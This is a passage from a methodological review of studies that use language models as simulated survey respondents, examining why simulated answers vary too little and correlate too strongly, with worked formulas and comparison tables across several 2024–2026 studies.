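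The follow-up also tested 14 decision models, a type of language model that several companies began offering in the autumn of 2026. A decision model reads a description and a list of questions and returns a probability for every answer option, without writing any text. Researchers then have to turn these probabilities into answers. In the main analysis, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė did this by rounding each item's expected score to the nearest option.

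The decision models' near-human median correlation of 0.28 depends on this rounding, because the expected score contains none of the randomness of an individual answer. Drawing each answer at random from the probabilities would add separate noise to each item and weaken the correlations. The near-human median is therefore not good evidence that decision models have learned how strongly people's attitudes are connected. The correlation also varied between decision models, from 0.13 to 0.44.

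The largest excess comes from a reference panel that Robinson built to compare four model families. Most of the panel covered 19 variables from the European Social Survey and the World Values Survey, including trust in institutions, happiness, health, income and attitudes to immigration. Robinson had each model generate 10,000 respondents from the same set of profiles. Each profile listed country, gender, marital status, education, citizenship, interest in politics and whether the person belonged to a religion. It also listed whether they had voted, signed a petition or joined a boycott, but not their party or ideology.

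Claude Opus 5 received 50 profiles per request and the other models 20. In each request, Robinson also included the full answers of three real respondents as examples and told the model to reflect "genuine heterogeneity". Robinson then calculated correlations within countries, so differences between countries, such as those between Danes and Bulgarians, could not produce the correlations.

| Correlation within countries | People | Claude Opus 5 | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-oss-120B |
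|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the police and income | 0.062 | 0.371 | 0.711 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Trust in the police and happiness | 0.205 | 0.495 | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Trust in the police and satisfaction with democracy | 0.380 | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.768 | 0.767 |
| Median absolute correlation, all 171 pairs | 0.127 | 0.476 | 0.696 | 0.644 | 0.641 |

The median simulated correlation was 3.7 to 5.5 times the human one. Among people in the same country, the correlation between income and trust in the police is 0.062, so income accounts for about 0.4% of the variance in trust. In the population simulated by Llama, it accounts for about half. A researcher who used that population to study trust in the police would probably conclude that income was one of the main causes of trust.

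The models also exaggerated weak correlations more than strong ones. Llama nearly doubled the correlation between trust in the police and satisfaction with democracy, but multiplied the one with income by more than ten. As a result, three correlations of very different strength among people became almost equally strong.

The panel also included smaller American datasets on health, employment and medical spending. Across all four topics, the simulated correlation was stronger than the human one in 98.2% of 738 comparisons. Because the same variables appear in many pairs, the comparisons are not independent, but the errors clearly go mostly in one direction.

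Robinson showed in separate experiments that part of this excess comes from generating many respondents in one reply. Some of the excess remains when each respondent has a separate request. In those experiments, which used 2,000 European profiles, the mean absolute correlation was still 0.36 for both Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.8-27B, against 0.19 among people. The simulated correlations differed from the human reference by 0.18 to 0.19 on average, while correlations in the real answers of the same 2,000 people differed from it by 0.018.

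### Simulated populations with weak correlations

Early studies of personality questionnaires seemed to find the opposite problem. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature zero, asking each of 104 items in a separate prompt. They gave the models 1,000 demographic personas, built from the age, sex, occupation, income, family situation and similar details of real participants in a large British personality survey. They also used 150 generic personas, which were descriptions of four or five sentences from an existing collection of invented people.

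With demographic personas, many items that were meant to measure the same trait hardly correlated at all. The usual summary of these correlations is Cronbach's alpha. If the k items of a subscale have equal variances and an average correlation of r, alpha is:

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Psychologists commonly want an alpha of at least 0.70. For a subscale with eight items, this requires an average correlation between items of about 0.23, while an alpha of 0.30 requires only 0.05. With the demographic personas, GPT-3.5 reached 0.70 on three of 13 subscales and GPT-4 on four. Several of the other alphas were between 0.10 and 0.50.

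Petrov and colleagues also found that traits correlated more weakly with measures such as positive mood or aggression when they used demographic personas than when they used generic ones. They did not compare these correlations with those among people, but they did have human data for the Big Five personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness). With demographic personas, the correlations between these traits were still higher than among people, though less clearly than with generic personas.

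So even this study found some correlations that were too strong. Traits that should have been fairly distinct were too closely related, although items that should have gone together were often nearly unrelated. These errors could offset each other in an average over all pairs of items. Both models are also long out of date, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

A clearer case of weaker correlations comes from a 2026 experiment in which Bang and colleagues tested a method called Anthology on current models. A model writes life stories of invented people, the researchers match each story to a survey respondent with similar demographics, and the model answers the questions with only the story in its prompt. On the op-ed survey, adjusted to the human percentages, the average correlation between issues was 0.55 times the human level for Qwen and 0.62 times for Gemma, compared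 with 1.54 and 2.43 times with ordinary demographic personas. Some of the drop may be due to random answering, since the test-retest reliability of the Anthology respondents was only 52% and 57% of the human level.

According to Bang and colleagues, Ma and Powell (2025) found in *Can large language models predict associations among human attitudes?* that models predicted associations between pairs of attitudes fairly well in aggregate. Simulated correlations could still be much too strong if models capture which attitudes go together but exaggerate how strongly. Robinson's results fit this explanation. When Llama generated ten respondents in each reply, the correlations were about three times too strong but ranked in nearly the right order.

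Argyle and colleagues never correlated two simulated answers with each other, so the close match they found with GPT-3 does not contradict stronger correlations among simulated respondents either.

### What explains the differences

Some of the variation comes from using ratios. In the Lithuanian follow-up, the median generative model's average correlation was 0.11 higher than that of the same employees. In Robinson's experiment with one respondent per request, the difference was about 0.17. These differences are fairly similar, but the ratios are 1.4 and 1.9, because the Lithuanian items all concern work and correlate more strongly among people. Ratios from surveys on very different topics are hard to compare, so it is better to report the average correlations for simulated and human respondents.

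The weak correlations in the personality study probably result more from the combination of personas and questions. Petrov and colleagues asked each question separately, so a simulated person's answers had nothing in common except the persona. It is hard to tell from a person's age and occupation whether they are talkative or moody. Petrov and colleagues suggest this is partly why the demographic personas did worse than the generic ones, which contained more clues about character.

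Bang and colleagues also asked Qwen and Gemma each question separately, but their personas stated a party and an ideology, and the questions were about politics. The model could use the same two facts to answer every question. The Anthology personas stated a party only if the life story mentioned one, and their correlations were weak again.

Robinson's profiles did not include a party either, and the Lithuanian profiles said little about how people answer. *Probable but Not Valid* reports that a statistical model predicting the Lithuanian answers from the same profiles was only 1.0% more accurate than one that used the answer frequencies of other employees. But in both studies the language model wrote all of a respondent's answers in one reply, so it could fit each answer to the previous ones. Strong correlations therefore seem to have at least two possible sources: a persona that points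 to the same answer on many questions, and earlier answers that remain in the prompt. Correlations were weakest where both were missing.

This account leaves several results unexplained. All generative models in the Lithuanian follow-up received the same profiles and questions, yet GPT-6 Luna was at the human level and most others were far above it. Claude Opus 5 had the weakest correlations in Robinson's panel even though it generated the most respondents per reply, which should have made them stronger. GPT-6.1 Sol had the most extreme result on the op-ed survey, but it was also the only model in that survey that gave all its answers at once. Without a run in which it answers each question separately, we can't tell how much of the 4.65 comes from the model and how much from the way the researchers asked.

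## Do stereotyped personas explain both the small variance and the strong correlations?

Simulated respondents usually give less varied answers than people, yet their answers correlate more strongly. These findings seem contradictory, because nearly identical answers would seem to leave little variation to correlate. A popular explanation for both is that language models answer as stereotypes. If every simulated Republican answers like a typical Republican, simulated Republicans hardly differ from one another, and party predicts nearly all their other answers. For political opinions, the evidence supports much of this explanation. But small variance alone does not make correlations strong, and when 37 models simulated Lithuanian employees, the differences between groups were on average no larger than those among the real employees.

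### Why correlations can rise as variance falls

Suppose that each answer has two parts:

x = g + e

The shared part, g, affects all of a respondent's answers, such as a general liking for government programmes. The specific part, e, affects only one item, such as an opinion about a particular road. It also includes carelessness and chance. If all these parts are independent, the correlation between two answers is, as before, the share of their variance that they have in common:

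r = Var(g) / (Var(g) + Var(e))

The correlation depends on the ratio between the two parts, not on the total amount of variance. Here are five invented populations:

| | Var(g) | Var(e) | Standard deviation | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.14 | 0.23 |
| Smaller specific part | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Smaller shared part | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 0.09 |
| Both parts halved | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
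| Larger shared part, smaller specific part | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.14 | 0.69 |

If a model leaves out much of what is specific to each item, the standard deviation falls by 27% and the correlation nearly doubles. If it leaves out some of what the items share, both the standard deviation and the correlation fall. Halving both the shared and the item-specific parts reduces the standard deviation by 29% and leaves the correlation unchanged. In the last population, the answers are exactly as spread out as people's answers, but the correlation is three times as strong.

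So variance compression, where simulated answers vary less than people's, can occur with stronger, weaker or unchanged correlations. To explain the strong correlations, we need to know which part of the variance is missing.

### Which variance is missing

Small variance was among the first problems researchers noticed in simulated survey answers. In 2023 tests, GPT-3.5 roughly reproduced Americans' average feelings towards various social groups, but its answers often varied much less than people's did.

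The Lithuanian audit by Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that simulated employees differed less from each other than real employees did. In the median model, the standard deviation of answers to each item was 55% of the human value for items on work performance and 47% for items on work engagement. Each simulated employee's answers to the 68 items also varied less, with an average standard deviation of 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. The simulated employees chose the end points of the scale less often than real employees (by 22 percentage points) and the midpoint more often (by 17 points).

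The within-respondent figure is consistent with a loss of the specific part. The shared part moves all of a person's answers up or down together, so it hardly affects how much those answers differ from one another, except on items worded in the opposite direction. But the figure would also fall if the average answers to different items were closer together in the simulated population than among people, so it doesn't establish that the specific part was lost.

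Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė argue that the narrow range itself inflates the correlations, because it leaves less room for disagreement. This can't be the whole explanation, since shrinking both parts of the formula by the same factor would leave the correlations unchanged.

A rough calculation suggests instead that both the shared and the specific part of the variance shrank, but the specific part shrank more. The simulated standard deviation was 55% of the human one, so the variance was 0.55² = 0.30 times the human variance. The average correlation was 0.36 in the median model and 0.25 among the same 100 people. If the human variance of an item is 1, the shared part is therefore about 0.25 among people and 0.36 × 0.30 = 0.11 in the simulation, a loss of a little over half. The specific part is about 0.75 among people and 0.19 in the simulation, a loss of about three quarters. These numbers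 combine medians from two analyses, so only the general picture is reliable.

Other predictors besides language models also lose variance. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. They gave three language models each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, along with the population's overall distribution of answers. The models then predicted the respondent's answers to 14 other questions. For comparison, they trained two ordinary statistical models on about 960 respondents at a time.

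| | Exactly correct answers | Standard deviation relative to people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 |
| Random forest, same information | 58.3% | 0.72 |
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 |

The random forest, which averages many decision trees, was more accurate than any of the language models, but its predictions varied less than those of two language models. The regression on demographics lost most of the variance.

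Best guesses generally vary less than the answers they predict. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average answer of all people who share the known facts. If those facts explain 20% of the variance in an answer, the variance of the guesses is 20% of the human variance, so their standard deviation is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 times the human one. An accurate predictor therefore produces a population with too little variation. In a good simulated population, answers differ from the best guess as often and as widely as people's answers do.

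The loss of variance also differed between questions. The language models' standard deviations were 0.83 to 1.09 times the human one for liking or disliking the Democratic Progressive Party, one of Taiwan's main parties. They were 0.32 to 0.46 times the human one for whether a strong leader who bypasses parliament would be good, and the random forest's was 0.20 times. Ku and colleagues conclude that answers closely tied to party keep most of their variance, while answers on matters of personal judgment lose most of it.

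Safety training doesn't consistently explain the small variance. When Ku and colleagues modified the models to remove their tendency to refuse requests, the relative standard deviation rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma.

### Flattening and caricature

Stereotyping can mean flattening, which reduces variance by making the members of a group too similar to each other, or caricature, which increases variance by exaggerating how the group differs from others.

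Suppose a country has two equally large parties, and voters rate two statements from 1 to 7. Among people, one party averages 3 on both statements and the other averages 5. Within each party, each rating has a variance of 3, and the two ratings are unrelated.

| | Party averages | Variance within parties | Overall standard deviation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 and 5 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.25 |
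| Flattened | 3 and 5 | 0.5 | 1.22 | 0.67 |
| Caricatured | 2.5 and 5.5 | 3 | 2.29 | 0.43 |
| Both | 2.5 and 5.5 | 0.5 | 1.66 | 0.82 |

Both errors strengthen the correlation, but only flattening reduces the variance. The flattened population also has exactly the right party averages. A model can therefore produce too little variance and too much correlation without exaggerating any difference between groups, just by answering too much like a typical member of each group.

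According to Ku and colleagues, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang found in *CoMPosT* (2023) that simulations of minority groups tend towards stereotyped caricature. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) are usually cited for flattening. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė summarise them as arguing that personas with a single attribute collapse into a few generic characters, and that models are especially poor at portraying people who belong to several groups.

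A persona can be a caricature before the model answers any questions. In *A Tale of Two Identities*, Rajtmajer and Wilson examined 1,512 personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. Compared with descriptions written by people, the personas overemphasized race and used too much culturally coded language. Researchers who let a language model write their personas may therefore add stereotypes that are not in the original survey records.

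Even a correct correlation can come from a stereotype. Kutzner and colleagues point out that a model may have learned the correlation from what outsiders write about a group rather than from what its members write. If outsiders are right about which opinions go together, the simulated correlation will look accurate, but that is no reason to trust the model on topics where they are wrong.

### How much party explains

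Bang and colleagues measured both errors directly for American parties, using the same personas and surveys that produced the strong correlations between political issues. The table shows each simulated value divided by the human value.

| | Gap between Democrats and Republicans | Standard deviation within parties | Share of variance explained by party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, op-ed survey | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 |
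| Qwen, General Social Survey | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 |
| Qwen, spending survey | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 |
| Gemma, op-ed survey | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 |
| Gemma, General Social Survey | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 |
| Gemma, spending survey | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, op-ed survey | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 |

Between two groups of real people, the ratio for the party gap was at most 1.09, and the ratio for the spread within parties was never below 1.00. All seven simulations therefore exaggerated the gap between parties and understated the spread within them. For Qwen, the exaggerated gap was the larger problem, because the spread within parties was only 9% to 17% too small. Gemma and GPT-6.1 Sol had serious problems with both.

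A share of variance can't exceed 100%, so the last ratio in the table implies that party explains at most 13% of the variance in real respondents' answers to the op-ed survey. If it explains 10% of that variance, it explains about 76% of the variance in GPT-6.1 Sol's answers.

Under the same assumption, Qwen's answers to the op-ed survey would vary slightly more in total than people's, because its wider party gap would more than make up for its smaller spread within parties. But its correlations between issues were 1.73 times as strong as people's. This is close to the last row of the first table, where the total variance is normal but too much of it is shared.

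A crude estimate suggests that exaggerated party differences could account for much of the excess correlation. On the spending survey, Bang and colleagues' random generator, which drew from the answers of each person's own party, reached 0.45 times the human correlation level. The correlation that party creates between two answers grows with the share of their variance that party explains. Multiplying 0.45 by the ratios in the table therefore gives a rough level for party alone, about 1.2 times the human level for Qwen and 1.7 times for Gemma, compared with actual levels of 1.58 and 2.04. The estimate is crude partly because some of the 0.45 is due to chance.

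Stereotyped personas do not account for all of the models' errors. Bang and colleagues adjusted the simulated answers so that their distribution within each party matched the human one. This necessarily removed the excess party gap, but the correlation matrix still differed from the human one by much more than two human samples differ from each other. Some of the remaining error may be in the pattern of the correlations rather than their overall strength.

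Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, reached a similar conclusion about party using 18 models and the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. The models relied heavily on party for every issue, and there was much less evidence that they used other characteristics accurately. They performed considerably worse for uncommon combinations such as Black Republicans. One would expect this if the models give party too much weight, because party is most misleading for people who are unusual members of their party.

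Taday Morocho (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, found that adding a persona hardly changed the answers to most items, and that large distortions were concentrated in a small number of questions and underrepresented subgroups. A correlation matrix that averages over many items can hide such cases.

### Holding the persona fixed

If personas create the strong correlations, the correlations should mostly disappear among respondents with the same persona traits. Barrie and Cerina found that holding these traits fixed reduced constraint far more among simulated respondents than among people.

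The arithmetic resembles that of a partial correlation, which measures how two answers correlate once a third variable is held fixed. If both answers have the same correlation t with a trait, the partial correlation is:

(r − t²) / (1 − t²)

Suppose two answers correlate at 0.25 among people, and each correlates at 0.3 with the trait. Holding the trait fixed lowers the correlation between the answers only to 0.18. In a simulated population, the answers might correlate at 0.60 with each other and each at 0.75 with the trait. Holding the trait fixed would then lower the correlation between them to 0.09.

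Barrie and Cerina's result is good evidence that the strong correlations depend on the persona, but weaker evidence of stereotyping. A simulated respondent has no childhood, friends or job except those in the prompt, so little besides the persona could connect its answers. When every question has a separate prompt, nothing else can connect them, so the correlations would depend on the persona even if the model weighed every trait correctly. To show that models weigh the traits too heavily, researchers have to compare how strongly the traits influence simulated answers with how strongly the same traits influence people's answers.

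### Over-determined personas

Suchecki and Florès made that comparison in November 2026. Each of their personas copied 31 attributes from a participant in the European Social Survey: the person's country, nine facts about their life (such as age, health and feelings about household income), and their answers to 21 questions about personal values. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. Each question had a separate prompt, so any correlation between answers had to come from the persona.

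Suchecki and Florès then used regression to predict the answers from the 31 attributes, separately for the people and for each model. They tested each regression on respondents not used to fit it. This divides the variance into a part that the persona explains and a part that it doesn't. The values in the table are averages over the 15 questions, scaled so that the human variance of each question is 1.

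| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variance not explained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |
| Effective dimensions | 9.67 | 5.03 | 5.31 |

The persona explained 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination. The simulated answers lacked most of the variation found among people with similar attributes.

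The number of effective dimensions measures how many independent patterns the answers contain. For a correlation matrix it depends only on the number of items, k, and the average squared correlation between different items, q:

effective dimensions = k / (1 + (k − 1)q)

It is 15 when the 15 items are uncorrelated and 1 when they are perfectly correlated. Solving for q gives a typical correlation (the square root of q) of 0.20 among people, 0.38 for Gemini and 0.36 for GPT-5-mini. The simulated correlations were therefore almost twice as strong as the human ones, although the models never saw two questions together.

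Total variance is again a poor guide to the correlations. GPT-5-mini's answers had 38% less variance than people's and Gemini's only 13% less, but Gemini's correlations were slightly stronger. On six of the 15 questions, Gemini's answers varied more than people's. For the statement that obedience is the most important thing for children to learn, the persona alone explained 1.22 times as much variance in both models as the total variance in human answers.

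For interest in politics, by contrast, the persona explained less variation in GPT-5-mini's answers, in absolute terms, than in people's answers, because the model's answers varied so little. GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas, while 33% of people gave that answer.

Careless answers could also make people look less predictable than they are. Suchecki and Florès calculated how much of the variance in human answers would have to be noise to close the gap with GPT-5-mini. For a typical question, it was more than three quarters, which is implausible for an established survey.

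Compared with people's answers, the two models also gave too much weight to personal values and too little to country. Personal values accounted for 37% of what the persona explained in people's answers, 53% in Gemini's and 70% in GPT-5-mini's. Country accounted for 32% in people's answers, 14% in Gemini's and 9% in GPT-5-mini's. The models gave the most weight to values that resembled the question. When GPT-5-mini answered a question about personal responsibility to reduce climate change, 62% of the persona's influence came from how much the persona cared about nature. Among people, that value accounted for 25%, and country mattered more.

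Stereotyped personas could explain the strong correlations, because the same few values in a profile would shape the answers about immigration, redistribution and trust. Those values have less influence on real people's answers, which also depend on much that the profile leaves out.

Stereotypes here include assumptions about which attitudes go together, as well as about the typical Pole or pensioner. The models answered as if anyone who values equal treatment must also favour redistribution. People do tend to hold both views together, but much less reliably.

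Some of the links between attributes and answers in the models' output do not hold among people even on average. The published question-level results imply that only about half of the variance that personas produce in Gemini's answers follows the human pattern for the same attributes. The rest comes from links that are weaker, absent or reversed in the human data. Accordingly, Gemini's answers correlated at only 0.28 with those of the matching people, while predictions from a regression on the same 31 attributes reached 0.44.

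To check that the attributes influence the answers, Suchecki and Florès removed the three most important ones for each question from 1,000 of GPT-5-mini's personas. The variance explained by the persona fell by 46%. But the other 28 attributes explained 25% more variance than before, so the model partly made up for the missing attributes by relying more on the others. On whether to allow immigrants of a different ethnic group into the country, the reduced persona explained more variance than the full one.

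The study's prompt introduced each persona as a consumer and always listed the values right before the question, which may have increased the values' influence. Both models are also much less capable than the best current ones. The GPT-6.1 Sol results on American parties suggest that newer models can have the same problem, although those results come from a different test.

### Changing one attribute at a time

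The strongest evidence against caricature comes from the Lithuanian audit. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed one field in an employee's profile, for example from manager to non-manager, and had the model answer the questionnaire again. They tested role, education and gender this way with all 37 models and averaged the size of the resulting change in score over 12 subscales. The table gives the results in human standard deviations.

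| | Average change in simulated scores | Range across models | Difference between human groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 0.49 | 0.18 to 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.14 to 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Gender | 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.15 | 0.11 |

When the persona's role or education changed, the scores almost always moved in the same direction as the human difference. Changing the role moved them about as far as managers and other employees actually differ. Changing the gender hardly moved most models' scores, and the human gender difference is about what chance alone would produce with 200 women and 63 men.

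This contradicts the claim that language models exaggerate group differences whenever a persona mentions a group. But models differ a lot. The change for role was 0.98 with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, about twice the human difference, and 0.22 with GPT-5.4 mini, about half the human difference.

The education result is less informative because only 15 of the real employees had no more than secondary education. With so few people, chance alone would produce an average difference of about 0.2.

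The comparison may also be too favourable to the models. Managers in the sample could also differ from other employees in age, education and years of work, and the human difference of 0.46 includes any effects of these differences. The experiment changed only the role. If managers and non-managers with otherwise identical profiles differ by less than 0.46, a change of 0.49 is an exaggeration. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė raise the related problem that a model may infer other changes from the one it is given.

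Most importantly, the result does not refute flattening. If two groups make up shares p and 1 − p of a population and their means differ by d, the difference contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. A third of the employees are managers, so a difference of 0.49 contributes 0.33 × 0.67 × 0.49² = 0.05, or 5% of the human variance. If the standard deviation of the simulated scores is half the human one, as it roughly was for single items, their variance is a quarter of the human variance. The same difference then accounts for 21% of the simulated variance.

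If role moves two scores by the same amount, its contribution to the correlation between them also rises from 0.05 to 0.21. A group difference of the right size can therefore produce a correlation that is much too strong, as in the flattened population with two parties. Suchecki and Florès's results are compatible with the Lithuanian ones for the same reason. The persona can explain too large a share of the variance because its effect is too large, because the remaining variance is too small, or both.

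Personas may still not explain all of the correlation between the simulated employees' answers. By the same calculation, role, education and gender together contribute at most about 0.24 to the correlation between two items, while the average correlation in the median model was 0.36. The rest could come from the other eight fields in the profile, such as the employee's rating of how intense recent changes at work had been, or from the model writing all 68 answers in a single reply.

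## Does the way the questions are asked create the correlations?

The way the questions are asked is only part of the cause of the correlations. Asking for ten simulated respondents in one request, rather than one per request, can more than double the error in the correlations, even with the same model, personas and questions. But correlations are often too strong even when every respondent, or every question, has a separate request.

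Researchers use three main procedures, which differ in what the model has in front of it when it chooses an answer.

| Procedure | What can make a respondent's answers correlate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One question per request | The persona | Suchecki and Florès |
| Whole questionnaire in one request | The persona and the respondent's earlier answers | Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė |
| Several respondents in one request | The persona, the respondent's earlier answers, and other respondents' profiles and answers | Robinson |

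### One question per request

When each question is asked in a separate request, a simulated respondent's answers have only the persona in common. Among 100 simulated 40-year-old Danish nurses, for example, those who say they trust the police are no more likely than the others to say they are happy. The expected correlation between the two answers is zero, although with 100 respondents chance will usually put it between -0.2 and 0.2.

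Answers can still correlate across different personas. In terms of the law of total covariance, the part within personas is zero and only the part between persona averages remains. If the persona explains a share R²x of the variance in one answer and R²y in the other, and the average answers correlate at ρ across personas, then:

r = ρ × √(R²x × R²y)

A persona that explains 20% of the variance in both answers can't produce a correlation above 0.2.

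Because of this limit, an accurate model would produce correlations that are too weak. The 31 attributes in the study by Suchecki and Florès explained only about 19% of the variance in people's answers, so a model that gave each attribute the same weight it has in the human data would produce correlations below the typical human value of 0.20. Gemini 2.5 Flash could exceed that value only by relying too heavily on the persona.

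In *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2026) trained language models on real survey answers. Their Qwen3.5-9B model matched people's answer percentages fairly well on 12 value items that it had not seen in training. But when it answered each item separately, Cronbach's alpha, which rises with the correlations between items, differed from the human value by 0.363 on average. The average difference fell to 0.084 in a version trained to use the respondent's earlier answers.

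When another model, Ministral-3-8B, separately answered each of four items about teachers' confidence in their own work, the resulting alpha was off by 0.831. Alpha can't exceed 1, so an error that large almost certainly means that the simulated answers hardly correlated. However, using earlier answers made the answer percentages for single items less accurate in 11 of 12 comparisons.

### The whole questionnaire in one request

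When a language model answers several questions in one reply, its earlier answers affect the probabilities of its later ones. This can be appropriate, because an early answer can reveal something about the respondent that the persona leaves out. A human interviewer would also expect someone who distrusts parliament to distrust the courts. The correlation becomes too strong if one answer shifts the model's next answer more than the relationship between those answers among people justifies.

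One of Robinson's experiments happens to isolate this effect. Two models repeatedly rated trust in parliament and trust in the judiciary, in a single reply, for respondents with identical profiles. When the models saw no other respondents' answers, the two ratings correlated at 0.61 on average for Qwen3.8-27B and at 0.09 for Llama-3.3-70B. Because the profiles were identical, asking for each rating in a separate request would have given a correlation of about zero. The first rating must therefore have strongly influenced the second for Qwen, but made little difference for Llama.

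Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė hypothesize a cruder form of influence, in which a model settles on one answer early in the questionnaire, such as 4 for positive statements, and reuses it for similarly worded items that measure something else.

They also split their Lithuanian questionnaire in two ways, using 30 employees and five models. One version used three requests, one for each established instrument, with a fourth, less established scale added to one of them. The other used 12 requests, one for each subscale. Compared with a single request, splitting the questionnaire into three moved the subscale scores by an average of 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations, depending on the model. Splitting it into 12 moved them by up to 1.26 standard deviations, for Llama 4 Maverick.

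Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė interpret these shifts as a loss of consistency in the persona. The shifts show that results from the two procedures are not interchangeable, but we can't infer from a change in average scores whether the correlations changed or which version was closer to people. The audit's statistics on subscale structure cover only the single-request version, so it did not test whether splitting the questionnaire reduces excess correlation.

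Splitting the questions by subscale into 12 requests would only partly test whether earlier answers cause the excess correlation, because the model would still answer all items from a subscale in one reply. If earlier answers are the cause, the split should weaken the correlations between subscales and leave those within subscales about the same.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, Lam, Voo and Ma (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 2,012 Singaporean participants in the World Values Survey. They compared correlations, measured with Cramér's V, and found that asking all the questions in one request worked better than splitting them over several.

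| | Several requests | One request |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration: pattern score | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Immigration: average difference from the human level | -0.167 | -0.123 |
| Ethics: pattern score | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Ethics: average difference from the human level | +0.060 | +0.018 |

A single request therefore doesn't always inflate associations, although it did for some pairs of questions. For example, the association between accepting casual sex and accepting sex outside marriage was 0.40 among people, 0.57 in simulations that used several requests and 0.88 in those that used one.

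The comparison is not fully direct. In the example Lam and colleagues print of their split procedure, all eight statements about immigration are in the same request, so those answers could influence each other under both procedures. The associations also come from little variation, since the simulated answers had only about a quarter of the human standard deviation and, on seven ethical questions, every simulated respondent gave the same answer.

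Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, simulated a South Korean survey about COVID-19 in which participants had rated 36 true and false claims. The researchers scored how well each person told the true claims from the false ones, and correlated this score with 12 facts from the persona, such as age and open-mindedness. With one claim per request, ten of the 12 simulated correlations had the same sign as the human ones, compared with seven when the model rated all 36 claims at once. But the simulated correlations were on average 1.48 times as strong as the human ones with one claim per request, compared with 1.07 times with all 36 at once.

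These correlations are between a persona and a simulated score, not between two simulated answers. They are consistent with a model relying more on the persona when it can't see earlier answers. If so, asking each question in a separate request removes one source of strong correlations, the earlier answers, but may strengthen the other, the persona.

Including a respondent's earlier answers in the prompt can also make combinations of answers more realistic. Kumagae and Kaneko normally included at most three. Including all the earlier answers was one of the changes that brought some models' simulated respondents closer to real people, though never as close as the Gaussian copula did.

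### Several respondents in one request

Asking for several respondents at once is cheaper, because the researcher sends the instructions and examples only once. Robinson cites Jahn and colleagues (2026), who asked for 50 respondents per reply in *Re-fielding replicability of silicon sample-based marketing research*, and Miklian, Hoelscher and Katsos (2026), who used batches of 30 to 50 in *Stochastic parrots or singing in harmony?*

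When a model generates several respondents in one request, the earlier respondents' answers are part of the text it continues. Later answers may therefore depend on earlier ones, even though the request doesn't ask for this. If the first few people who trust the police are also happy and well paid, the model may repeat that pattern in later respondents.

Robinson's main experiment, from September 2026, tested this with 2,000 profiles from the European Social Survey, 100 from each of 20 countries. Each prompt included the real answers of three other people as examples. Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.3-70B answered 19 questions for the same profiles, with either one or ten respondents per request. Robinson ran each version three times and compared the 171 within-country correlations between answers with those of 19,896 other participants.

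| | Qwen, one per request | Qwen, ten per request | Llama, one per request | Llama, ten per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute difference from human correlations | 0.183 | 0.278 | 0.187 | 0.415 |
| Correlation level (0.193 among people) | 0.360 | 0.459 | 0.355 | 0.596 |

Across the three runs, the error was 48% to 58% higher for Qwen and 114% to 127% higher for Llama with ten respondents per request than with one. It grew for at least 155 of the 171 correlations in every Qwen run and at least 148 in every Llama run. With one respondent per request, both models were only slightly more accurate than guessing a correlation of zero for every pair, and with ten they were clearly less accurate than that.

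When Qwen generated ten people per request, its correlations largely kept their order, with a rank correlation of 0.864, as Llama's did. After rescaling, the error was about 0.10 for both models, whether they generated one respondent or ten at a time, so the larger requests mainly exaggerated the strength of the correlations.

The result held at a lower temperature, and when Robinson removed an instruction to preserve individual variation. Three of the six ten-person runs fell below Robinson's quality threshold of 99% valid respondents because some requests returned invalid answers. But the error also rose in the runs that met the threshold, and when the software forced the model to use the correct format. The error rose by about 55% for both models in a second dataset, the American health survey NHANES. The evidence was weaker in a third dataset, on income and work in Massachusetts, because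 all the ten-person runs had too many invalid answers and the effect for Llama changed direction between runs.

Larger requests also had an advantage. In all three datasets, they brought the answers to individual questions closer to the human distributions.

The experiment measures the effect of adding other respondents to a request, which is only part of the effect of earlier answers. Even with one respondent per request, the model wrote all 19 of that person's answers in one reply, so the person's earlier answers could still affect later ones. Robinson's reference panel includes both effects.

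### Changing and hiding the earlier answers

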